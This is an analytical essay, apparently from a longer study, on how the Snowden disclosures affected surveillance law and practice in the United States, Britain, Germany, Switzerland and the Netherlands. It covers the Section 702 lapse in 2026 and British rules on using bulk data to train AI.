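Goldsmith expected the United States to change its surveillance policies when it learned something new about them. Researchers can use Snowden's disclosures to test that prediction, because the disclosures changed what the public knew within days and the government later declassified much of what it had been doing before. They can compare the periods before and after the disclosures and ask how much of the difference the disclosures caused.

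Such studies are weak evidence about causes when several things change at once. In the two years after June 2013, the Islamic State group seized large parts of Iraq and Syria, technology companies encrypted more of their customers' messages, and courts ruled on the NSA's programmes. The law behind one of those programmes was also close to expiring under a sunset clause, which ends a legal power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The results are also partly secret, so researchers may not know whether an agency that closes one programme gets the same information from another. The NSA stopped collecting records of Americans' emails in bulk in 2011. Four years later *The New York Times* reported, from a document it had obtained through a lawsuit, that the agency had found other ways to get much of the same data, including collecting it abroad, where looser rules applied.

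Journalists published the Verizon order on 5 June 2013 and the PRISM documents a day later. In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records that the Verizon order had revealed, but it renewed the law behind PRISM in 2018 and again in 2024. Exposure alone can't explain the difference, because the public learned of both programmes in the same week.

### The phone-records programme

President Bush began the bulk collection of phone records in October 2001 on his own authority. In 2006 the government moved the program under Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the FBI ask the surveillance court for "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation. The court accepted that every American's call records were relevant because any of them might turn out to matter.

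The NSA kept the records for five years. An analyst who had reasonable grounds to link a number to a terrorist group could search for its contacts, then their contacts, and then the contacts of those contacts. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified files, later calculated that if each number has 75 new contacts, a search reaches 5,625 numbers at the second step and more than 420,000 at the third.

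Before June 2013, the internal checks on the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records had all allowed it to continue. Surveillance court judges had renewed the orders more than thirty times. The intelligence committees knew about the orders, but in March 2013 the director of national intelligence falsely denied at a public hearing that the NSA collected such data. No court had heard arguments from an opponent of the programme.

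In July 2013, within weeks of Snowden's leak, the House rejected a proposal to defund the NSA's phone records programme by only 217 votes to 205. Officials had said that the agency's surveillance programmes helped to disrupt 54 terrorist plots or other events. When senators pressed the NSA's deputy director, he could offer only one case in which the phone records might have been decisive, that of a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab. In 2020 an appeals court read the classified file and found that it did not support the impression officials had given of the programme's role in that case.

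In January 2014 the oversight board reported that it could not find "a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. It also concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. Rachel Brand, one of the dissenters, objected that nobody should judge a preventive programme only by the plots it has already stopped. But the programme had been running for twelve years, and her point is fairer for one in its first year or two.

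Obama limited searches to two steps and required the court to approve each number, but he left the larger change to Congress. A first reform bill won 58 votes in the Senate in November 2014, two short of the 60 it needed. Some opponents had cited the threat from Islamic State. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection. The section was due to expire on 1 June. The Senate's Republican leaders wanted to renew it unchanged but did not have the votes, so it lapsed briefly. On 2 June the Senate passed the USA FREEDOM Act by 67 votes to 32, and Obama signed it the same day.

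Under the act, phone companies kept the records. The NSA had to get a court order for a particular number or other identifier, and the companies then supplied records up to two steps of contact away from it. The act also let the surveillance court hear from outside lawyers in cases that raised new legal questions. Bulk collection under Section 215 stopped at the end of November 2015.

The replacement lasted about three years. It was narrower in law but still very large, because many people are within two steps of a target. In 2017 the NSA received 534 million call records, some of them duplicates, from orders covering 40 targets. In June 2018 the agency announced that it was deleting every record it had received under the system since 2015, because companies had sent some that it had no right to hold. It found more errors later that year and shut the system down in early 2019. The oversight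 board reported in 2020 that the system had cost $100 million and had twice given the FBI information it did not already have. One of those tips led to a new investigation.

Section 215 expired in March 2020. The House and Senate had passed different bills to renew it, but Trump threatened a veto and Congress abandoned the effort. Older and narrower powers to demand business records remain. The number of unique identifiers, such as email addresses, in the material collected under these powers rose from 63,260 in 2024 to 268,369 in 2025, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

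### Did illegitimacy or uselessness end it?

There is good evidence that the NSA could have dropped the programme for its own reasons. It ended its bulk collection of email records in 2011, after two senators had questioned the collection's value in secret and two years before the public heard of it. In March 2015 the Associated Press reported that, before Snowden's leak, some NSA officials had proposed giving up the phone records too because they cost more than they were worth. *The Washington Post* reported in 2014 that the agency was collecting less than 30% of American call data, mainly because it had not kept up with the growth of mobile phones. The replacement was lawful and Congress had debated it openly, but the agency closed it because it was expensive and prone to errors. By then, few members of the public were still objecting.

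Yet the phone-records programme had continued for twelve years despite being useless. The internal proposal to end it had not reached the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, and the Associated Press's sources thought he would have rejected it. He defended the programme in public after the leak. The board began its study only because legislators and Obama asked for one after the disclosures, and opponents could bring their court cases only because a newspaper had printed the Verizon order. Once the programme was exposed, officials had to show people with no stake in it that it was valuable, and they could not.

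The most likely explanation is therefore that public and legal objections ended bulk collection in 2015, and that poor results ended its replacement in 2019. The programme's value to officials (B in the previous section's inequality) was small, so a moderate threat of consequences was enough to outweigh it. This limits what the case can prove about social licence, because many officials had little need for the programme they gave up.

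### Section 702 and the warrant votes

Officials say they need Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act far more than the phone records. Congress passed Section 702 in 2008, and PRISM ran under it. It lets the government collect the calls, emails and other messages of foreigners abroad through American companies, without a court order for each target. In July 2014 the oversight board, which had found no successes from the phone records, reported about thirty cases in which Section 702 had given the first lead to unknown terrorists or plots. By 2026 the government said that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing drew on it.

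The two programmes also differed in whom they covered. The phone-records programme covered nearly everyone in the country, while Section 702 is aimed at foreigners abroad, who have no vote in American elections. Section 702 still collects Americans' calls and messages to its targets. The FBI and other agencies can then search the stored data for a particular American (a "US-person query") without showing a judge any evidence against that person. Most of the dispute since 2013 has been about these searches.

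Support in Congress fell after Snowden, but not below a majority.

| Renewal | House | Senate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, before Snowden | 301–118 | 73–23 | 5 years |
| 2018 | 256–164 | 65–34 | 6 years |
| 2024 | 273–147 | 60–34 | 2 years |

Snowden can't account for all of this decline. Many Republicans turned against the FBI because it had surveilled a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign under a different part of the act. In April 2024 Trump urged Republicans to "KILL FISA", and enough of them rebelled to stop the bill from reaching the floor. Speaker Mike Johnson brought it back with a term of two years instead of five, partly because some conservatives hoped that Trump would be president when it expired.

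The House then voted on an amendment to require a warrant for most US-person queries. It failed on a 212 to 212 tie, with both parties split. One more vote in favour would have put a warrant rule into the bill that went to the Senate, where a narrower version failed by 42 to 50. These votes were the closest that critics of Section 702 had come to changing how the agencies use it.

Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), which largely ended FBI searches meant only to find evidence of ordinary crimes. It also added penalties for misuse and required agents to record their reasons and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching for information about an American. The Brennan Center points out that the FBI had already adopted most of these procedures, and judges that the act did more to expand surveillance than to limit it. RISAA widened the range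 of companies that the government could compel to help. It also added drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence, and in April 2025 the surveillance court approved collection for that purpose.

### What the official counts show

Because of the disclosures, the government has published surveillance statistics every year since June 2014. The main figures for Section 702 moved in opposite directions.

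| Year | US-person queries by the FBI | Foreign targets |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | 246,073 |
| 2023 | 57,094 | 268,590 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 291,824 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 349,823 |

FBI queries fell by 94% between 2022 and 2025. They had already fallen by more than half by the end of 2023, before RISAA existed, and fell by another 90% in 2024, the year it took effect. During the earlier drop, the FBI was tightening its own rules after criticism from the surveillance court, and Congress was preparing to vote. The FBI may have acted because the court told it to, because it feared losing the power, or both. The earlier drop looks much like anticipatory restraint, but officials had already been caught, so they were responding to exposure as well as expecting more of it.

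The 2024 and 2025 counts are less reliable than they look because they omit searches the FBI made with a filtering tool. ODNI attributes the low numbers to technical and policy controls and to the caution of individual agents. It wrote that queries had "increased slightly" in 2025, although they rose 34%. It also warns that it often can't disclose why a figure changed without revealing secrets, so outsiders can't test its explanation for the trend.

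ODNI did explain one change, and its explanation shows how little can be learned from a single number. In 2025 the NSA revealed the identities of 24,487 Americans or American organisations to other agencies that had asked for them, up from 12,873 in 2024. ODNI attributed the increase to one report about foreign hackers trying to break into US infrastructure. Many of those identified may have been victims rather than suspects.

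The number of foreign targets has almost quadrupled since 2013, when the government counted 89,138. The reforms were not meant to reduce it. Legislators objected to searches for Americans, and those searches fell, while collection from foreigners grew by 20% in 2025 alone. Any restraint that social licence placed on the programme therefore protected Americans, who could vote.

### How the law came to lapse in 2026

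RISAA's two-year term ended in April 2026. In March the surveillance court had approved the programme for another year but warned of possible deficiencies in certain search techniques. Members of both parties again held out for a warrant rule, and Congress first gave itself ten more days, according to *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026), a message to supporters of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The House then passed a three-year renewal, but according to ABC 17 News, the Senate would not take it up because House conservatives had attached an unrelated cryptocurrency measure. At the end of April the House voted 261 to 111 to accept a shorter extension from the Senate, which moved the deadline to 12 June.

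By early June negotiators were close to a three-year renewal of Section 702 with moderate reforms but no warrant rule. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte to be acting director of national intelligence after Tulsi Gabbard resigned. Pulte ran the federal agency that regulates housing finance, was known for using that job to attack people Trump regarded as enemies, and had no national security experience. The director helps to certify Section 702 surveillance, and even Democrats who had long supported the law refused to renew it while Pulte was the choice.

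On 5 June seven Republican senators joined Democrats to block a renewal bill on a procedural vote, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). Those Republicans wanted changes to the surveillance itself. The opposition now combined two objections, one to what the law allowed and another to the person who would use it.

On 11 June the House rejected an extension to 2 July by 218 votes to 198, with seven Democrats in favour and 19 Republicans against. Republican leaders had used a fast-track procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, or 278 votes, but the extension did not win even a simple majority. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) quotes Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a longtime supporter of Section 702, on what Pulte might do with Americans' data: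 "It's a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old." In Axios' *House rejects last-ditch FISA extension ahead of Friday deadline* (2026), Democratic leaders including Himes said Trump appeared to have picked Pulte for his willingness to search government databases for damaging material on political opponents.

Within hours Trump announced a nominee for the permanent post, the federal prosecutor Jay Clayton, but said that Pulte would serve for a short time. Both houses of Congress had left Washington. Section 702 expired under its sunset clause at the end of 12 June, for the first time since Congress enacted it in 2008.

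### Why collection did not stop

Companies went on handing over messages after the repeal because the agencies' authority to collect them can continue after the statute ends. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, which advises legislators, explains that the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify to the surveillance court each year what they intend to collect and under what procedures. The court reviews the procedures and can approve collection for up to a year. The government then sends directives to phone and internet companies, which must supply the messages of the targets it names.

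Under a transition rule that Congress wrote with the sunset clause, any order, authorisation or directive in force on the day of repeal continues until it expires, and the old law continues to govern it. Because the court had approved a year of collection in March, the agencies can continue collecting until 17 March 2027. The government can also ask the court to force an unwilling company to comply, and the court can hold the company in contempt.

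Before the lapse, legislators warned that companies might refuse to cooperate, but they overstated the legal grounds for refusal. Rick Crawford, the committee's Republican chairman, said that companies would lose their protection from lawsuits, but the transition rule expressly preserves it. Himes said that the theory had "never been tested in court", which was true only in the narrow sense that no court had ruled on a lapse of Section 702 itself. In 2008, Yahoo resisted a directive issued under a temporary law that preceded Section 702 and had already expired. The surveillance court ruled that the directive was still binding, and an appeals panel upheld the decision. According to the Brennan Center, Congress later made the transition rule clearer, and a company that defies a valid directive faces fines of at least $250,000 a day.

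People on opposite sides of the debate agreed that the immediate danger from the lapse was small. In Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), a report by NPR, Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, said the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", though he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could easily avoid. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, who wants a warrant rule, expected the court to settle any challenge within weeks.

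The cooperation went as they predicted, and it weakened the case for urgent renewal. A House Republican complained in the Washington Examiner's *Cellphone companies still collecting surveillance data on foreign threats despite FISA lapse* that the cooperation made a long-term renewal very difficult. The transition rule reduced the lapse's effect on the agencies, but it also removed their supporters' best argument, that the country would lose this intelligence on the day the law expired.

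The agencies' supporters also prepared a way around Congress. On 6 June the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies identify the targets they might lose and other ways to collect on them, and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. Such an order could not simply recreate Section 702, because companies have legal duties to protect their customers' messages. But agencies can collect much abroad on the president's authority, without the surveillance court's supervision. If they did so after March 2027, Section 702's published counts would fall, and outsiders could mistake the drop for less surveillance.

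### Where renewal stands

Replacing Pulte did not revive the law, and some members of both parties still wanted warrants. Trump had said in June that any action on the law should come with an unrelated bill on voter identification. He also told Clayton not to attend his first confirmation hearing, which delayed the nomination by weeks. The Senate confirmed Clayton on 28 July by 51 votes to 47, with no Democrat in favour. By then Pulte had announced five rounds of dismissals at the intelligence office, which cut its staff by about 30%, according to Roll Call's *Jay Clayton confirmed as director of national intelligence* (2026).

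In November's midterm elections Democrats won control of both houses of Congress from January. The result divided the party's leaders on intelligence from its critics of surveillance. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported that Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, wanted to renew Section 702 before the new members arrive by attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted to renew it by then. He said next year would bring "a very different 702", meaning that he expected the new Congress to demand more changes than the outgoing one.

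Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator who has sought limits on the programme for years, opposes renewing it in this session without major reforms, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Clayton, the attorney general and the CIA director wrote to Congress in November that delay would endanger lives. More than 25 civil society groups wrote on 12 November against adding the renewal to the defence bill without a proper debate and vote. As of 18 November, negotiators for the two houses had not settled whether the bill would include the renewal, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (anoni.net community, 2026).

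If Congress does nothing by 17 March 2027, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It could not get orders for anything like 350,000 people, and many of them would not meet the test. That would be a far larger loss to the agencies than any that followed Snowden's disclosures.

### Which links held

Exposure led to reform, but only after somebody broke the law. For seven years the people with lawful access to the phone-records programme had approved it or kept quiet. The reforms made some disclosure routine, through annual statistics and published court rulings, and critics used both in later fights over renewal. Disclosure remains incomplete. In April 2026 the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to finish its declassification review of the court's March ruling and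 publish it within 15 days. The government had not published it when the law lapsed, nor by early December.

Disapproval led to a change in the law where the agencies could not show that a programme was useful, and to internal rules, fewer searches and a tied vote where they could. It had more effect in 2026 than at any time since 2013, though the Democrats refused to renew the powers largely because of Pulte. Many of them had accepted the same powers when other people held them, and their leaders were trying to restore the powers within six months.

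The penalties were the weakest part. Prosecutors charged Snowden, but no senior official is known to have lost a job or faced charges over the phone-records programme, and the director who gave the false denial stayed in office until 2017. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the oversight board, leaving it without the quorum it needs to issue reports. Congress can penalise the agencies by letting a law expire, as it did in 2026, but the transition rule delayed that penalty for nine months, during which the agencies could keep collecting, lobby for renewal and look for substitutes.

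## Before and after Snowden in Britain and Europe

European governments faced the same disclosures as the United States but had different institutions. Britain had the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, and Germany had a constitutional court that can strike down statutes. Dutch and Swiss citizens could force a national vote on an intelligence law. All four countries are also subject to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which enforces the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 of the convention protects private life and correspondence, and Article 10 protects freedom of expression.

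Comparing these countries gives only a rough idea of how much institutions matter. Islamist attacks in Paris, Brussels, Nice, Berlin and Manchester between 2015 and 2017 gave governments reasons to want more surveillance while they were writing their reforms. GCHQ was also at the centre of Snowden's documents, whereas the Swiss service hardly appeared in them.

### A breach that publication cured

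In July 2013 Parliament's intelligence committee cleared GCHQ of using PRISM to get round British law. Liberty, Amnesty International, Privacy International and others took the question to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. The government would not confirm or deny most of what they alleged, so the tribunal heard five days of argument in July 2014 on assumed facts. It then held closed hearings that only the government's lawyers and the tribunal's own counsel attended, according to *Past intelligence sharing by GCHQ unlawful* (2015), a summary by the London barristers at Brick Court Chambers.

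After those hearings the government disclosed an outline of rules it had never published. Broadly, a British agency could ask a foreign partner for raw intercepted messages only if it already had a warrant covering them, or if asking without one was not a deliberate attempt to avoid the warrant requirement.

In December 2014 the tribunal held that the arrangements complied with the convention now that the public could read the outline. In February 2015 it held that they had not complied before the outline was public. This was the first complaint against the intelligence services that the tribunal had upheld in its fifteen-year history, as Bernal points out in *Liberty and others vs. GCHQ and others*. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the Strasbourg court later quoted the tribunal's declaration that the regime had contravened the convention "but now complies".

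GCHQ did not have to stop receiving American material. Privacy International's *GCHQ-NSA intelligence sharing unlawful, says UK surveillance tribunal*, a press release from one of the winning groups, attributed the breach to the secrecy of the rules, and publishing part of them was enough to end it. The ruling did establish that people must be able to find out, at least in outline, how the state may obtain their messages, which makes a deep secret shallower without changing the activity itself. The June 2015 ruling on Amnesty's messages came from the same case, in which the tribunal also upheld a complaint by a South African legal charity.

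### What the 2016 Act put into law

The Home Office's *Report on the Operation of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023) counts 198 recommendations from three reviews of British surveillance, by the parliamentary committee, the RUSI panel and David Anderson, a barrister who was then the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation. All three reviews concluded that the powers were still vital. The House of Commons passed the resulting bill by 444 votes to 69 in June 2016, after Labour had won some changes, and it became law that November.

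While the reviews were under way, the government admitted to powers that Parliament had never knowingly debated. One was the use of bulk personal datasets, such as passport files, travel records and telephone directories, which cover many people, most of them of no interest to the agencies. The agencies had relied on such datasets for more than a century, but the public first learned of their use from the parliamentary committee in March 2015. Another was an arrangement under a 1984 telecommunications law, through which phone companies had given MI5 call records in bulk since 2005. In October 2016 the tribunal ruled that both practices had breached Article 8 while they were secret.

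| Power | When the government admitted it | Who approved it before the Act | Who approved it after the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk interception of messages | 2014, in outline, in court evidence | Minister | Minister and judge |
| Bulk phone and internet records from companies | November 2015 | Minister | Minister and judge |
| Hacking of devices | February 2015 | Minister | Minister and judge |
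| Bulk personal datasets | March 2015 | Agency's own managers | Minister and judge |

The two-stage approval in the last column is known as the double lock. A minister authorises a warrant, and a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must approve it before it takes effect, except in emergencies. The Act also merged the three commissioners' offices into one, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), with its own technical advisers, much as the RUSI panel had wanted. But it gave the government a new power to order internet companies to keep, for up to a year, a record of the online services each customer had connected to.

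### Limits, or a legal footing?

Supporters of the Act regard it as a real constraint. Joseph Cannataci, the UN's expert on privacy, had called British oversight a joke in 2015, but in 2018 he praised Britain for adopting a framework that protected privacy without weakening security. Anderson (2023), in *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, described the Act as a decisive change in transparency and oversight. His review also contains some of the best evidence that the rules had an effect. MI5 took a median of over three months to get a new warrant for a bulk dataset, and officers complained that paperwork made them miss opportunities and put off data scientists.

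Critics think the Act mainly legalised what the agencies were already doing. All four powers in the table continued, now with explicit statutory authority. Liberty objected to the bulk powers in principle. Anderson said the Act's technical concepts were "more of an upgrade" to the surveillance law of 2000. He added that its safeguards had helped win support in Parliament and among the public, and had made possible an agreement giving British investigators quicker access to data held by American companies. Goldsmith's remark that resistance had "blessed" Bush's policies fits Britain well, since the powers were more secure after the scandal than before it.

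Both descriptions are accurate. The Act changed who had to give permission and how much the public knew, but the scale of collection still depended on what the agencies thought they needed. In the United States, Congress ended bulk collection of domestic phone records. Nothing similar happened in Britain, where no review reported that a programme was useless. Anderson reviewed the case for the bulk powers in 2016 with a security-cleared team. He found three of them valuable and said the case for the fourth, bulk hacking, was sound but not yet proven, and Parliament kept all four.

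The Strasbourg court took nearly eight years to decide the challenge brought by Big Brother Watch and other groups in 2013. In May 2021 its Grand Chamber, the court's highest panel, accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk. But it ruled that Britain's former system had broken Articles 8 and 10 because a minister, rather than someone independent of the government, authorised the warrants; applications did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use; and search terms linked to a particular person, such as an email address, needed no prior approval. The 2016 Act had already stopped ministers from authorising warrants alone. The government later added a rule requiring independent approval before analysts look for journalists' sources in bulk material. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, who partly dissented, wrote that the court had "opened the gates for an electronic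 'Big Brother' in Europe".

### The 2024 amendment and the case for AI training

The most important relaxation since 2016 came from the government's wish to train AI. In 2023 the Home Office asked Anderson to examine its proposals, and he spent long periods inside the three agencies. They told him they needed large amounts of varied data to train machine-learning models, and the best data was usually public. GCHQ's researchers had used bulk datasets to build a search model that finds related words in both English and a foreign language, so analysts could sort documents in languages they did not read. MI5 said its analysts could label pictures to teach a model to spot firearms.

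Much of this material counted as bulk personal data because it mentioned people. A standard training set might contain billions of web pages, and the 2016 rules required an agency to check every set for sensitive information, often by hand, before keeping it. Companies and universities could use the same pages without a warrant. The agencies added that engineers training a model want only the patterns in the data as a whole and are not looking anyone up. Anderson accepted most of this and endorsed lighter rules for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, provided that a judicial commissioner approved which datasets, or classes of dataset, qualified.

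Parliament passed the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* the following April, and the lighter rules took effect on 14 October 2024. Ministers no longer approve datasets of this kind. The head of an agency, or an official acting on their behalf, authorises each one, and a judge must agree that it qualifies. But a judge can also approve a whole category in advance, and for the next year the agency can add datasets in that category without returning to the judge. Officials must consider how private the data is, whether the people in it made it public, whether an editor or other professional controlled its publication, how widely known it is and how others have already used it.

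The amendment also lengthened warrants for the more sensitive datasets from six months to twelve. But agencies now need a double-lock warrant to search a dataset on someone else's computers, such as a company's commercial database. IPCO had asked the government in 2019 to consider bringing these searches under its oversight.

The government's notes to the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* give innocuous-sounding examples of the material covered, such as online encyclopaedias and established news media. MI5 and MI6 estimated in 2023 that about 20% of their bulk datasets would qualify, and GCHQ estimated about 8%. Privacy International replied that no technical change since 2016 had made the old safeguards unworkable, and that planners had foreseen most of the trends. Its *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* criticised the draft guidance under the amendment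 for leaving too much room for arbitrary decisions.

The disagreement is largely about where the harm arises. If it comes from an officer reading a person's records, training a model on news articles does little harm. But a model can do things that no single record allows. Someone who posts a photograph publicly may have a low expectation of privacy in that picture, but a face-recognition system trained on millions of such pictures can pick strangers out of a crowd. The factors listed in the Act cover the data and its past but not what the agency plans to build with it. Anderson thought the intended use might be relevant, but said no more because the agencies had not presented a developed case on it. Warrants still cover intercepted messages when an agency runs a model over them, though no judge has to approve what the model has learned to look for. Anderson suggested that a future law might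 have to focus less on how agencies acquire bulk data and more on how they analyse it. He expected Parliament to need to replace the whole Act by the 2030s.

Few members of the public objected. Anderson held an open consultation but was not allowed to describe the proposals as fully as he wished. He reported that the responses were few but good. A decade after Snowden, mainly a handful of specialist groups took an interest in a change to what British agencies may do with data about ordinary people.

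### What the overseers were told

The lighter rules rely heavily on the agencies' own assessments, since a judge usually sees only what an agency chooses to include in its application. British courts have had reason to doubt some of those accounts. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that MI5 had for years unlawfully held intercepted data in systems without proper controls on copying and deletion, and that home secretaries had kept signing warrants without making adequate enquiries.

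In July 2026 the government promised to tighten its control of MI5 after a report on another case (Lawless, 2026, *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts about a neo-Nazi informer*). MI5 had said in sworn evidence that it had neither confirmed nor denied that a man accused of attacking his partner was its informant. In fact, an MI5 officer had told a BBC journalist that he was. The judges had no independent way to check the evidence, but the journalist knew from that conversation that it was false. Most warrant applications involve no outsider who could recognise false evidence in this way.

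IPCO has also published the failures it finds, in detail that its predecessors seldom gave. Its annual report for 2025 disclosed that GCHQ could not account for thousands of memory sticks, discs and other storage devices, some of which may have held intercepted data, and that it had wrongly linked innocent people to terrorism. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) explains that a method for finding unknown suspects had failed because one internet application worked in an unusual way. Officers stopped five people at ports or airports, detained them, copied the contents of their devices and took their biometrics. IPCO thought GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem. The commissioner did not say that AI was involved, but the case shows how a faulty method for picking out suspects can go unnoticed until someone has been detained.

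### Germany gives foreigners rights

In 2013 the Snowden documents suggested that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. A parliamentary inquiry then found that Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had itself run searches for the NSA against European targets. In 2016 parliament passed a law that explicitly permitted the BND to intercept foreigners' communications in bulk from within Germany. Up to that point, as in Britain, exposure was followed by legalisation.

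Reporters Without Borders and several journalists, most of them foreigners, challenged the law. On 19 May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled for them, holding that the constitution's protection of private communications binds the German state even when it spies on foreigners abroad. The court allowed bulk surveillance abroad to continue in principle, since a government needs to know what is happening outside its borders. But the law had to limit the purposes of surveillance and the amount of data collected, protect journalists and lawyers, restrict what the BND shared with other countries, and provide independent oversight with court-like powers. The judges gave parliament until the end of 2021 to change the law.

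Germany's new law took effect in January 2022. It created the Independent Control Council, which has six former federal judges who must approve the BND's bulk surveillance in advance, and separate staff who check it afterwards. It also caps collection at 30% of the capacity of the world's telecommunications networks, a limit so high that it can hardly restrain anyone. Reporters Without Borders went back to court over the law. Even so, Germany now gives foreigners abroad a legal protection that Congress has never given to the targets of Section 702. The European Court of Human Rights also extended protection to people abroad in 2023, when it ruled that two men living outside Britain could rely on Article 8 against GCHQ's bulk interception. The British tribunal had refused to hear their complaints because they lived abroad.

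Social licence explains little of this. Foreign journalists cannot vote in Germany, and there was no popular campaign for them like the one over Merkel's phone. They won because the constitution let them sue and the court was willing to treat them as having rights. Exposure still mattered, because without the inquiry they would have known much less about what they were challenging.

The German court has also said more than most courts about automated analysis. In the 2020 judgment it wrote that the law might have to regulate the BND's algorithms so that independent overseers could reconstruct, in general, how they work. In February 2023 it ruled on state laws that let police in Hesse and Hamburg search across their databases with software, which in Hesse came from the American company Palantir. The judges held that combining data automatically can intrude on people in ways that collecting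 it did not, and that the law must set stricter conditions for more powerful methods. They were especially concerned about software that learns and changes its own criteria. The requirement for stricter conditions is close to the principle that Anderson wanted Britain to consider, but the case concerned police software that was publicly known. A court can impose such conditions on a secret service only if someone can find out what software it uses.

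### Two countries that voted

Surveillance seldom decides elections, so election results show little about whether the public accepts it. The referendums that Switzerland and the Netherlands held on intelligence laws come closest to a direct measure of social licence.

| | Switzerland | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 25 September 2016 | 21 March 2018 |
| Turnout | 43% | 51.5% |
| In favour | 65.5% | 46.5% |
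| Against | 34.5% | 49.4% |
| Blank | Not included | 4.0% |
| Effect | Binding | Advisory |

The Swiss had been wary of their security services since 1989, when they learned that the federal police had kept secret files on some 900,000 people. For years afterwards the intelligence service could not tap phones or hack computers. The new law allowed both, and let the service search data on cables that cross the border. A judge and the defence minister had to approve each use of the most intrusive powers, which officials expected to need in about ten cases a year. Opponents gathered enough signatures to force a referendum, but lost by almost two to one after a year of terrorist attacks in neighbouring countries.

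The 65.5% of voters who backed the law approved it as officials had described it, so the result does not show majority support for everything the service later did under it. In January 2024 the Swiss magazine *Republik* reported that the cable searches also scanned the communications of people in Switzerland, despite assurances before the vote. In November 2025 the Federal Administrative Court found that the system did not protect people adequately against abuse, in breach of the constitution and the European convention, and gave the authorities five years to correct it.

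Five Amsterdam students started the petition that led to the Dutch vote, which came after both houses of parliament had passed the law. Opponents nicknamed it the "dragnet law" because it extended bulk interception from radio and satellite to cables. The law also created a commission, known by its Dutch initials as the TIB, which had to approve the most intrusive operations before they began. Votes against the law exceeded votes for it by 2.9 percentage points, but because of blank ballots they made up just under half of the total.

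The vote was not binding, and the government went ahead on 1 May 2018, less than six weeks later, but the result led it to make concessions. It promised that interception would be "as targeted as possible", a test that parliament later wrote into the law. The agencies had to ask every year to keep data from bulk interception, instead of keeping it for three years automatically. They also had to assess foreign services before sharing unexamined data with them, and ministers said that for the next few years the agencies would almost never intercept cable traffic that both began and ended in the Netherlands. Parliament abolished the advisory referendum that July, as the governing parties had already planned, so Dutch citizens could not use one again when ministers wanted the limits changed.

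The agencies then complained that the rules, and the TIB's strict reading of "as targeted as possible", kept them from using cable interception against Russian and Chinese hackers. A four-year temporary law that took effect in July 2024 loosened several of these limits. For investigations into countries that run hacking campaigns against the Netherlands, it moved some checks from the TIB, which rules in advance, to another oversight body, which monitors operations as they run and gained the power to stop them. It also let the agencies explore cable traffic without meeting the "as targeted as possible" test and keep bulk datasets for longer. Bert Hubert, a technical expert on the TIB, had resigned in 2022 in protest at the plan. Despite the new power to stop operations, the law reversed much of what the voters had won.

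The two votes suggest that public acceptance depends heavily on when people are asked and what they are told. Neither campaign said much about machine learning.

### How much anyone knows about British AI

Nobody has asked British voters about the agencies' use of AI, and the public has little information on which to base a view. In November 2026 Privacy International published its attempt to find out what the agencies do. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, the longer account of its research, explains that the group had to "surmise, piece-meal" from leaked documents, vaguely worded procurement notices, policy papers and the public remarks of spy chiefs. The group also reasoned from what other countries' agencies do and what commercial tools can do.

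From this, Privacy International concluded that British agencies are probably using AI to summarise and translate documents, search large collections for key facts, judge the sentiment of messages, map people's relationships, track and predict their movements, and identify targets. The evidence is stronger for some of these uses than for others. The chiefs of MI6 and the CIA said publicly in 2024 that their services used AI to summarise material and find information in a "sea of data". Anderson, who had seen inside the agencies, confirmed in 2023 that they had used machine translation, audio processing and software for sorting large datasets for years. He said that, until then, the tools had sorted material and people had made the decisions about it. Privacy International had no comparable evidence that British agencies analyse sentiment or predict movements. The two countries' agencies work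 closely together, so an inference from American practice may well be right, but it doesn't establish how often a British service uses such a tool or how much weight an officer gives its output.

Spending is easier to trace. In July 2025 the government allocated another £330 million over four years to an investment fund for technologies with both civilian and security uses, which may include AI. A newspaper reported in 2021 that Amazon would host the agencies' data. These are signs of capacity, but they don't reveal how the agencies use it, because the same data centre could run a profiling system or a payroll.

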